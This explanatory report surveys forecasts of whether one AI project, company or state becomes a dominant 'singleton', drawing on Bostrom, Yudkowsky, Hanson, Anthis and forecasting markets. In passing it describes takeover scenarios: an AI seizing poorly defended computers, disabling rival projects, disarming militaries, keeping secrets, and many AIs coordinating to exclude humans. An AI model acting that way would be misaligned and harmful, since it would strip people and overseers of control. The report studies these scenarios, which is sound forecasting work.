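# How likely is it that one AI project or state ends up dominant? The probabilities stated by AI risk thinkers and their critics

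## What is a singleton, and what can a probability of one refer to?

Writers on the risks of advanced AI have disagreed since the 1990s about whether the technology will leave one actor in control of the world or several in rough balance. The one actor might be a machine, a company, a government or a handful of people. Several writers have estimated the probability that one actor ends up in control, and their estimates range from one percent or less to well over half. The estimates differ partly because the writers disagree about the future and partly because they use the same name for different events.

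In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as a person in all areas, and superintelligence means AI far beyond that. What people should do before superintelligence arrives depends partly on how many superintelligences to expect. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, points out that if a single AI will make all the decisions, getting its values right might be the only problem worth solving. If there will be several powerful agents, it may matter more to build institutions that keep cooperation worthwhile for every agent, including humans.

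### Singletons and decisive leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other things, this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

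A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent AI that no one could thwart, or a human mind that someone had copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton without a government. A moral code that told its followers to favor other followers could spread until holdouts would gain by joining, and if the code was demanding enough, it could then coordinate the whole world. A singleton can contain any number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

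So someone who thinks a world federation is likely and an AI dictator is absurd can consistently assign a high probability to a singleton. Hoffman uses the word more narrowly, to mean a single superintelligent agent that controls everything, which excludes a world federation.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination, whether or not its holder uses it. The phrase comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, how large a lead is needed depends on the agent's situation. A technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening destruction, since it may require safety from every present and future attack.

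An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without forming a singleton. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It is debatable whether that lead was decisive, but if it was, the United States never used it to form a singleton. A singleton could also form without any state having had a decisive lead, for example if states merged into a world federation by treaty.

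"Unipolar" and "multipolar" are looser terms. In a unipolar outcome, one actor holds overriding power, while in a multipolar outcome, several actors of comparable power remain. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, calls a future unipolar if one superintelligence shapes it and multipolar if several do. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Raemon and Dakara call an outcome multipolar if no single AI or agent takes over the world. If one government ended up ruling everybody with the help of twenty different superintelligences, the outcome would look multipolar by the definition in *The Polarity Problem*, but it would be unipolar by the Alignment Forum's definition and a singleton by Bostrom's.

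### Takeoff

Many arguments about dominance depend on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. People measure its speed by how long it takes or by how sharply economic growth accelerates. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

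A separate distinction is whether a takeoff is local, with the rapid gains staying inside one project, or global, with the gains spreading across many projects and the economy. A takeoff that is both fast and local is called "foom", in which one initially small AI project outgrows the rest of the world combined.

Hoffman argues that whether the gains stay local depends first on what developers do with their discoveries. If they sell each new algorithm as soon as it is marketable, any rival with capital can buy the same progress, and power concentrates mostly as wealth ordinarily does. If most progress stays inside the project that made it, the leader can at some point stop using its AI to earn money and put all of its output into improving the AI itself, leaving rivals with nothing to buy. Hoffman adds that rivals might still keep up, because the leader may find it most profitable to rent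 out its AI, its secrets may leak, or further intelligence may bring diminishing returns.

### Five ways in which the event varies

A sentence like "there is a 40 percent chance that one actor ends up dominant" leaves at least five things unspecified.

The probability of a singleton depends heavily on which kinds of actor count. A forecaster who gives 20 percent each to a dominant AI, a dominant company and a dominant state puts the probability at 60 percent if all three count, but at 20 percent if only an AI does. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 essay, discusses the prospect of an "AI hegemon", an entity that wields superintelligence and thereby gains so much economic or political power that no rival or coalition of rivals can constrain it. Its author thought that either a company or the US government could end up in that position, and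 that a faster transition favored the company. A commenter doubted that the hegemon would be human in any sense if the transition was fast.

The hegemon must be so dominant that no coalition could challenge it, a much stronger condition than "unipolar" in international relations. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* quotes the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who describe it as a widely accepted truth that the world is "no longer unipolar". That implies it once was, though the United States never governed Russia or China. Commenters on *Pause at least after unipolarity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also used the term in different senses. One held that a prediction of a unipolar world order by 2000 would have come true. Another replied that even in 2000 the United States would have had trouble stopping China in an AI race, because China had nuclear weapons.

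A forecast of dominance can easily omit how long it would last. Bostrom thought that a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge, and Hoffman treats stability as overwhelmingly likely. But some people would count it as a unipolar takeoff if a company led the world for eighteen months and then lost its lead.

The probability of a singleton depends on the deadline, because one is at least as likely to form eventually as it is to form by 2050. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will *eventually* form a singleton. It has no deadline, so a person could find the hypothesis likely and still give a singleton a five percent chance of forming this century.

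Finally, many forecasts are conditional. *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, resolves in 2050. It assumes the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. In October 2024 the pooled answer was 50 percent, with a range from 17 to 74 percent, from 54 forecasters. By November 2025 it had fallen to 33 percent, from 59 forecasters. Such a drop in about a year, with hardly any new participants, suggests that few of them hold a firm view. Someone who accepts the 33 percent and thinks transformative AI is 80 percent likely by 2050 should put the probability of a singleton arriving by that route at 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26 percent.

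### An argument about what to count

In 2021, two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, identified in the thread as Daniel and Brian, realized partway through an argument how much depended on a definition. Daniel is probably the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, since the commenter argued from the Spanish conquest of Mexico, as Kokotajlo (2020) had done in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*.

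Daniel considered a unipolar takeoff likely, at more than 50 percent but less than 90. Brian expected a multipolar one, with many AGIs that could monitor each other. Daniel counted a takeoff as unipolar if one AI, or one clan of copies of the same AI, was sufficiently far ahead of the others during the relevant period, or if the AIs that mattered had such similar values and worldviews that no serious failure of cooperation was expected.

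Brian considered the second half of that already multipolar, since he used the word for any situation in which agents have nontrivially different values. He thought small differences in training data would be enough to produce such a situation. Humans are almost clones of one another and learn from fairly similar experience, yet their values differ a good deal. Daniel answered that people care about the distinction because they worry about conflict, so the definition should depend on whether conflict is a significant possibility. He then granted that a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not on Brian's definition.

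His expectations about the world had not changed. He had only reclassified the futures in which several AIs with slightly different values get along. If he had put 65 percent on a unipolar takeoff in his own sense (a made-up figure within his range), the concession would mean that he gave those futures more than 15 percent.

Brian did not think his own definition settled every case either. The United States contains 330 million people with different values, yet people still treat it as one actor. Many AIs under a common system of government could also count as one actor. Bostrom would have agreed, since his definition allows a singleton to be as internally diverse as its inhabitants want. So a future could be multipolar by Brian's definition and a singleton by Bostrom's.

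### Anthis's forecast and the market on it

In *My Answers to the Big Questions*, the social scientist Jacy Anthis (2021) lists his beliefs with a probability for each. One belief is that there will be only one superintelligence for long enough that it becomes more powerful than any single government, which he calls "unipolar AI takeoff". He raised his probability for it from 65 to 70 percent on 28 February 2023 and to 75 percent on 14 November 2024. The only reason he recorded was that he had come to expect AGI sooner. In March 2026 he moved his median date for AGI from 2036 to 2032 but did not change the 75 percent.

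Anthis gives 70 percent to a takeoff slower than the midpoint of the "soft" versus "hard" debate as it stood in 2021, so his forecast of a single winner does not rest on an especially fast takeoff. It is unclear how long he expects the step from the first AGI to the first superintelligence to take. His list gives 77 percent to less than a year, but his log of changes shows the probability of at least a year falling from 77 to 67 percent in March 2026. One of the two entries must be a mistake.

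A user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, turned the belief about one superintelligence into a market. Its title, which begins *There will be only one superintelligence*, is about whether that AI will last alone long enough to become a singleton. The full question under the title uses Anthis's own wording, and the test is whether the superintelligence has more power than any single government. Anthis explained in the comments that the answer is yes if the first superintelligence passes this test before a second one appears. When another commenter suggested that several specialized superintelligences might come first, each strong in different fields, Anthis replied that he counted only general ones, because otherwise he would need ad hoc exceptions to keep existing AIs from qualifying.

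Suppose the first superintelligence overtakes the US government on a Monday and an equally powerful rival appears that Friday. The market resolves yes, although there is no singleton in Bostrom's sense. The same is true if the superintelligence is stronger than each government separately but an alliance of governments could still shut it down. The market resolves no, even though the world has a singleton, if two superintelligences appear together and later merge under one authority, or if a world state runs a dozen of them from the start. Anthis's 75 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of a singleton.

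In April 2025 the market stood at 64 percent, with 18 traders and a closing date in 2300. The price is very weak evidence. Nobody betting now can expect to see the question settled at its deadline, and play money gives people little reason to correct a price they think is wrong.

### Explicit, near-explicit and inferred estimates

This report grades credences, the probabilities that people assign to claims, by how directly they were stated. An estimate is explicit if the person gave a number for the event itself. It is near-explicit if the person used a verbal probability such as "likely", or gave a number for a closely related event. It is inferred if somebody else worked the number out from what the person said. The same number can therefore get different grades for different events. Anthis's 75 percent is an explicit estimate of what he calls unipolar takeoff, but only a near-explicit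 estimate of a singleton. Bostrom's remark that the singleton hypothesis is "more likely true than not" is also near-explicit, and implies only that his probability is above 50 percent.

The probability of a singleton differs from the probability of human extinction or of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Many AIs could take over together, and a singleton could leave humans alive or even in charge. In his list, for example, Anthis gives 75 percent to a unipolar takeoff and 70 percent to AGI not causing human extinction, which leaves 30 percent for extinction. Together, these figures imply at least a 45 percent probability of a unipolar takeoff without extinction from AGI (0.75 + 0.70 − 1). He never stated that number, so it counts as inferred.

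## How likely did Nick Bostrom think a singleton was?

Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form in the long run, but he gave no numerical probability and did not think it had to come from AI. His clearest statement is in *What is a Singleton?*, published in a journal in 2006 and based on informal remarks from 2002. In it, he calls the singleton hypothesis an open question but says that, in his opinion, it is "more likely true than not".

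Most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a singleton would hold in a world without advanced AI. Human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international alliances, and if the trend continues, it ends in a single political unit. Some problems, such as arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonize space, may be impossible to solve without a singleton, so support for one could grow as they get worse. A catastrophe could speed up political integration, as the two world wars did by prompting the creation of the League of Nations and the United Nations. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to run, though cryptography might make some kinds harder. Only one of Bostrom's routes involves somebody getting a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision) and stopping everyone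 else from catching up.

The historical trend is weak evidence that the last few blocs would merge into one. Rivalry with neighbors drove much of the growth of states, and it is unclear what would drive this final merger. The League of Nations and the UN both left their members sovereign. But the hypothesis is easy to satisfy, since Bostrom would count even a world in which all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values on their own. It allows many routes and sets no deadline, so a probability above 50 percent is not a bold claim.

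### How long the takeoff would last

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how long a machine would take to get from the intelligence of an ordinary adult to far beyond that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom considers a slow takeoff improbable, though he concedes that nothing in history has changed the world as much in so short a time as a fast or moderate one would.

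Bostrom's argument starts from a formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. He expected recalcitrance to be low around human level because, once the software works, its owners could run it on many more computers, and within weeks it could read a large part of what humanity has written. He also expected the effort to rise, at first because a promising system attracts money and researchers, and later because the system does the research itself. The "crossover" is his term for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

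In one of Bostrom's illustrations, outside effort stays at a constant level *c*, and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the system's intelligence *I*. Before the system contributes to its own improvement, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and Bostrom sets *c* so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. From the crossover on, the system adds its own intelligence to the effort, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling then takes only 7.5 months, and intelligence becomes infinite in the equation 18 months after the crossover, although physical limits would prevent this in practice.

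In this model, how intelligence grows depends on recalcitrance, meaning how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stayed constant, the system's work on itself would produce exponential growth. If each improvement became harder in proportion to the intelligence already reached, the extra difficulty would cancel out the extra effort, and growth would be linear. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration and admits that the shape of the real curve is unknown. He concludes that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely" and that a slow one cannot be excluded.

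### How far ahead the leader would be

In chapter 5, Bostrom asks whether one project would get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. He compares the length of the takeoff with the gaps between rivals in past technology races. The table shows his six examples from the Cold War.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
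| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. So Bostrom considers it "highly unlikely" that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and "highly likely" that several would go through a slow one together. A moderate takeoff "could easily go either way".

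The fusion bomb shows how imprecise such figures are. Bostrom's gap of 36 months does not fit the dates beside it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in August 1953 and a full two-stage design in November 1955. Bostrom presumably measured to the second test, since the gap to the first is only nine months. It would be even harder to date when an AI project "had" the technology.

Two projects' takeoffs can overlap and still produce one winner. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and a leader who starts six months before the next project. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap grows once the one in front passes the top and starts rolling down. Kokotajlo later argued in AI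 Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a more gradual takeoff could have one winner.

The final stage lasts three months in Bostrom's example, so a leader more than three months ahead would finish before the follower's crossover. Five of the six gaps in the table are longer than that. If the final stage took six months, only three would be long enough. The historical gaps therefore favor a single winner only if progress speeds up sharply at the end, which chapter 4 could not establish.

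Bostrom also discusses what might narrow or widen a lead. Followers can copy the leader or spy on it, and merely learning that something is possible helps them. Governments can tax the leader, break it up or seize it. But a follower that is too far behind may not understand what there is to copy, and the leader may be able to sabotage rivals. An AI would also have an advantage over a human organization in keeping secrets, since its parts need not have interests of their own. Bostrom thought that better surveillance might shorten the gaps between projects but would not eliminate them, because some projects will have better staff or better luck, and a rival that sees a superior approach may need many months to switch to it.

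A participant called Larks questioned that last claim in an online reading group on the book. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Larks asked why a government with access to the leader's code could not simply run it. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, answered that the follower might take a while to admit that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be written for different hardware. These are reasons to expect some delay, but it is hard to see how they would add up to the years it took to copy a nuclear bomb. A country that steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a country that steals a finished AI needs only enough of the right computers.

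Bostrom recognized that his examples were imperfect because they involved physical infrastructure, and he added one that didn't. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. This shows that a purely intellectual lead can last for years. However, the academics didn't know that anyone was ahead of them, and the rivals of a leading AI project probably would know.

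A long lead may also be worth less than it seems. The United States had the atomic bomb 49 months before any other country, and Bostrom says only that it "may have had" a decisive military advantage. A commenter in Grace's reading group doubted even that, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The small American arsenal could have destroyed a few cities, which might not have crippled it. If a four-year lead was not enough then, a lead of a few months will be enough for an AI project only if each month brings a far greater gain in power.

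### Whether the winner would use its lead

According to Bostrom, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both urged the United States to exploit its nuclear monopoly by threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Stalin rejected the plan because he expected to be outvoted.

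Bostrom lists several things that hold human organizations back and argues that they might not restrain an AI:

- Extra resources matter less and less to people and states. A state will typically not risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of having ten times as much, but an AI might care as much about the last unit of resources as about the first.
- People often follow moral rules, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. An AI might simply maximize.
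- Revolutions rarely turn out as planned, and people know it. A superintelligence might be less uncertain about the result.
- Conspirators have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. An AI that is a single agent does not have this problem.
- Conquest by nuclear war would have been appallingly costly. With a large enough technological lead, the winner might disarm everyone without killing anybody, or persuade other populations to give up their weapons.

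Bostrom concludes from this that there is "an increased likelihood" that a power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would form a singleton. The increase is relative to powers like the United States in 1945, so the probability could still be below one half.

The list is much more persuasive for an AI that acts on its own than for a government that controls one. Officials with an obedient superintelligence would get better advice and find it easier to take over, but they would still have moral scruples and worry about being pushed aside by their colleagues. Forethought's newer essay, *AGI and World Government*, also leaves the choice open. It suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm all other military powers without bloodshed, but that it could also give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders.

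### No number in the book

*Superintelligence* gives no probability for a singleton. Bostrom comes closest in chapter 14, where he writes that "a singleton is likely to emerge". He limits this claim to cases where the intelligence explosion favors a single winner, presumably because it is fast, and there has been no extensive collaboration beforehand. With more collaboration, several projects might synchronize their takeoffs, or countries might build a superintelligence together and refuse to let it become a world government.

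The book's verbal probabilities are too vague to yield a reliable number. Suppose they mean a 95 percent chance of a single winner in a fast takeoff, 50 percent in a moderate one and 10 percent in a slow one. A reader who gives these takeoffs probabilities of 10, 50 and 40 percent gets an overall chance of about 39 percent, while one who gives them 60, 30 and 10 percent gets 73 percent. Both readers agree with Bostrom that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. Both figures also assume that the winner would use its lead.

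Bostrom was willing to give a number for at least one other event, existential disaster. In *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), he recalls having argued in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the risk of such a disaster this century below 25 percent.

In chapter 11 of the book, Bostrom also gives reasons why a world with several superintelligent powers might not stay that way. One is a second transition, in which the first superintelligences are human minds copied onto computers and they later invent a self-improving AI. Research might by then be running thousands of times faster than today, so a lead of a few days could be decisive, unless secrets also leaked thousands of times faster. Organizations staffed by perfectly loyal copied minds could also grow larger than any human company or state. Finally, the powers could agree on a treaty, and an agency strong enough to enforce it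 against all of them would itself be a singleton. A multipolar outcome at first would therefore count only slightly against the opinion he published in 2006.

### Hanson's and Wu's objections

The economist Robin Hanson had argued in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was more confident than Bostrom in a fast, local takeoff, or "foom". When *Superintelligence* came out, Hanson complained on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that the book gives no argument for expecting foom and "just assumes that the reader thinks foom likely enough" to be worth the analysis. He asked how a single project could improve software so much faster than the rest of the world, which is trying just as hard and would benefit from much the same feedback.

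Hanson was not entirely fair to the book. He quoted the sentence about a singleton being "likely to emerge" without the words that mark it as the second of two cases, which makes Bostrom seem to predict a winner-takes-all explosion outright. Bostrom also does argue for a short takeoff in Chapter 4. But Hanson's complaint about locality is largely right, because the chapter mostly explains why one system would improve quickly and gives much less reason to think that the systems next to it would not. Grace noticed the same gap. She pointed out that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from outside it, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar pace. She added that AI could outperform all of humanity without putting anyone in charge, if its maker sold copies to many customers with different aims.

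In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that none of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a singleton makes domination by a single AI certain. The takeoff may not be fast. An AI with many goals may find that taking control of the world is not its best action overall. Progress may slow at the top, letting others catch up. Rivals may also be developing in secret, so that the leader does not know whom to disable.

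Most of Wu's objections are compatible with Bostrom's position, since Bostrom never claimed certainty. Wu concludes that nobody should neglect the possibility of competition between several AIs, and a person who put 70 percent on a singleton could agree. Wu's stronger objection is that rivals do not have to match the leader, because it usually takes less time to acquire the means to resist domination than the means to dominate. Bostrom's example of a six-month lead assumes that a superintelligence could disable a project that had not yet reached the crossover. That seems plausible if the rival is a small laboratory, but needs a separate argument if it is a state with nuclear weapons. Bostrom describes a sufficient lead as one that would allow bloodless disarmament, without estimating how many months ahead a project would have to be.

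### The 2025 paper

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that the companies developing AGI should be open to investors from all over the world, and that governments should promise not to seize them. The model allows for either one leading company or several, and he remains agnostic about which is better. He writes that having several is closer to the present situation and "might be what happens by default".

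In the paper, Bostrom treats a single leader as largely something that governments would have to create. They could subsidize one company, keep advanced chips from its competitors, waive antitrust law or refuse to license anyone else. He thinks countries such as China might continue their own projects even if they owned shares in an American one. He also doubts that any international project feasible now would be large enough to get a commanding lead.

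The proposal is mainly meant for the years before full superintelligence, so it need not be a retreat from Bostrom's 2014 view. Even if several companies are competing at that stage, one could still come to dominate. Bostrom notes that investors could buy shares in all the plausible contenders in case one of them "wins" and becomes a monopolist. He also still plans for a fast takeoff as one possible scenario. In a preamble to the version posted on LessWrong in August 2025, he says he is not proposing the model out of very high conviction.

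Bostrom's view of who would lead did change. In 2014 he could not rule out a lone hacker, and he thought governments would probably try to nationalize any project they believed was close to a takeoff. By 2025 he was writing mainly about large American companies and arguing that nationalizing them would be a mistake. He gave no probability that one of these companies, or anyone else, would become a singleton, and he did not withdraw his earlier opinion that a singleton will probably form eventually.

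## How sure was Eliezer Yudkowsky that one AI would outgrow everyone else?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that by default one AI would outgrow everyone else. He was much surer of this than Bostrom, but he gave no percentage in his main statements of the view either. His most direct wording, from 2013, is that his expectations "lean toward" it.

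Yudkowsky made his case in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their live debate in 2011.

### A threshold for self-improvement

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing an AI that people improve from one that improves itself. Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed about the same. An AI could use its gains to increase its own intelligence, and he expected this to produce either very little improvement or a great deal. A program that optimizes its own code might get 50 percent faster once and then never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that could rewrite some of its own rules, made a few useful changes and then stalled. Steady growth between these extremes would require each round of improvement to get harder at just the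 right rate, which he considered an unlikely coincidence.

In a toy model, Yudkowsky assumed that computing power grows as *y* = e^*t* while humans do the research. Once the researchers themselves run on those computers, growth follows d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), reaches infinity at time *C*. He did not take this result literally, and he doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff.

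In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), he illustrated the threshold with the nuclear reactor that physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to less than one. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. For an AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The programmers have to keep improving the AI themselves until that number passes one, after which its improvement accelerates without them.

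His evidence that AI could cross such a threshold came partly from human evolution. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a similar anatomy, yet humans can do vastly more. He called this only a light suggestion, because five million years leaves time for many separate changes. An AI might also cross the threshold without any new idea, by renting more computers or taking over badly defended ones on the internet. It might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas brains in the human line took five million years to grow about fivefold.

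### Why the gains would stay with one AI

A whole industry could cross the threshold together, so none of this implies a single winner. Yudkowsky argued separately that the gains would stay with one AI.

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. If progress depends on a few big ideas, one team can have the decisive idea while everyone else lacks it. Hanson believed that progress consists of thousands of small improvements, in which case a large community will find more of them than any one team.

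Yudkowsky also expected rivals to have trouble copying the leader. In 2008, AI programs rarely used what another program had learned. He argued that even two AIs with identical source code would each form their own internal concept of an apple, and would need a special language to exchange what they knew about it. Sharing knowledge would be even harder for AIs with different designs. An AI able to adapt other AIs' improvements to its own design could already do AI research, and by then he expected the takeoff to have started somewhere.

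Finally, the leader might refuse to share its discoveries. A rival could offer a billion dollars for one, but an AI that could use it to take over the world would gain more by keeping it secret.

Later developments have weakened the point about copying. Most leading language models now use versions of one design, the transformer, and developers often train one model on text generated by another. The point about secrecy has held up better, since companies still guard the code and trained parameters of their best models.

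In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if some local entity tends to end up with the *option* of becoming a singleton. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky thought that with nanotechnology one participant would probably pull ahead only if the participants did not share their progress, but that with AI even a participant in a sharing agreement could make one more discovery and be able to take over.

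Whether the winner would do so depends on its goals. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with no concern for people comparing 10 units of value from trade with 1,000 from taking over the universe. But he hoped that a well-designed AI would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and eventually disappear.

### What he called "likely"

On 11 December 2008, Yudkowsky listed his positions without arguing for them in a post called "What I Think, If Not Why". He called it "likely" that the takeoff, if it happens at all, will seem fast to humans. This near-explicit estimate covers only the takeoff's speed, not how many AIs take part. He asserted the threshold itself without giving a probability.

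Yudkowsky then added that the takeoff didn't have to happen in one week, and that one lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a *local* foom, and that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". So he cared more about where the gains happened than how quickly they came.

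But the leader's head start matters more in a slower takeoff. In another comment, Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would improve by two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and nanotechnology. Suppose it improves a millionfold, at a steady rate, over two years. Its capability then doubles about every 37 days. A rival on the same path but seven days behind would have 88 percent of the leader's capability, too much for the leader to dominate it, while a rival six months behind would have about 3 percent. A two-year takeoff therefore produces one winner only if the leader is many months ahead or the others cannot follow the same path.

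Two days before he published the list, Yudkowsky had argued that a takeoff would probably last less than a week or more than a century. He pointed out that the range in between is narrow on a scale from the shortest physically meaningful time to the age of the universe. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument. It is a weak one, because if a takeoff requires experiments, purchases and new chips, its length depends on how long those take. Two years also falls in the middle of the range he had called unlikely.

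### Leaning toward one winner

The 2013 paper contains his most careful comparison of a local and a global takeoff. At the local extreme, a few projects keep their research secret, and one of them crosses the threshold because of an idea that the others lack. Its capability rises sharply toward the end, so a seven-day lead becomes a huge advantage. The AI can then shut down or restrict its competitors, and the result is a singleton in Bostrom's sense. At the global extreme, many similar AIs trade improvements, and when the leader has solved 90 percent of a problem, somebody else has solved 88 percent. An inventor earns far more by selling an innovation than by using it alone.

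Yudkowsky wrote that he leaned toward expecting the local scenario, mainly because he thought the returns on self-improvement would be large enough to outweigh most other considerations. He gave an exaggerated example that even he did not find plausible, in which a simple trick leads to superintelligence within five seconds and the runner-up does not happen to find it in the same five seconds.

To a lesser degree, the incompatibility of the AI designs of the time impressed him, but Hanson had shifted his view on this point. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and Yudkowsky now considered the scenario with many AIs "not completely unthinkable". In 2008 he had listed a similar scenario among the things that should not happen. He also allowed that policy might decide the outcome, for example if a well-funded project got far enough ahead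 of its competitors.

"Lean toward" suggests a probability above one half, and "not completely unthinkable" suggests a rather low probability for the alternative. But neither phrase implies a specific number, and Yudkowsky was comparing two extremes without saying how likely the outcomes between them were.

Elsewhere in the paper he gave a rough figure for a different event. New AI systems keep passing the previous best combinations of intelligence and computing power, and he put the chance that the *next* such advance would set off a foom at "much less than 50%". He based this on Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* tries a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next try, or about 5 percent after 20 advances without a foom. He thought it much more likely that some advance would set off a foom within the coming decades.

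In an online exchange with the novelist Greg Egan, Yudkowsky put the odds that badly made AI wipes out humanity at "easily larger than 10%". This doesn't set a minimum or maximum for the odds that one AI becomes dominant, since either could happen without the other.

### What changed after 2020

In September 2021, Yudkowsky looked back on his 2008 debate with Hanson in an online chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He had been surprised by how little architectural complexity AI needed before it began to generalize, and by how much it gained from extra computing power. He thought events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. But he conceded that AI might reach roughly human level by scaling alone, without recursive self-improvement, and might then stay at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while before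 any foom. By 2022 he was calling this progress without self-improvement the kind of weird surprise the future tends to bring.

He was probably right to count this as evidence for rapid gains, but it is evidence against a single winner. In 2008 he expected one project to pull ahead because it had an insight that nobody else had. If progress depends mainly on computing power, any rival with enough money can buy it, and everyone can see who is buying the most. One company might still win by outspending the rest, but that is a different argument, and a weaker one as long as several companies can raise similar sums.

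In a written conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged Yudkowsky's early writing on recursive self-improvement. Around the same time, Yudkowsky still strongly predicted a foom once AI got well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. He was less sure of a foom the further AI was below that level.

### Many AIs that leave humans out

Yudkowsky did not think that humans would be much safer with many superintelligences than with one. In 2008 he told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with one another than that humans would keep pace with AIs. He feared even a global takeoff, in which many AIs advance together, because he thought they "would have no trouble coordinating" to cut humans out of their legal system. Hanson disagreed, arguing that the AIs would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves.

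The 2013 paper gives two reasons why humans would be outsiders. AIs could not easily install their improvements in human brains, so humans would resemble a poor country in which nobody can invest. AIs might also be able to verify that another AI's promise was sincere by inspecting its source code, but they could not check a human's promise this way. Unless some AIs cared about people for people's own sake, the AIs might bargain only with each other.

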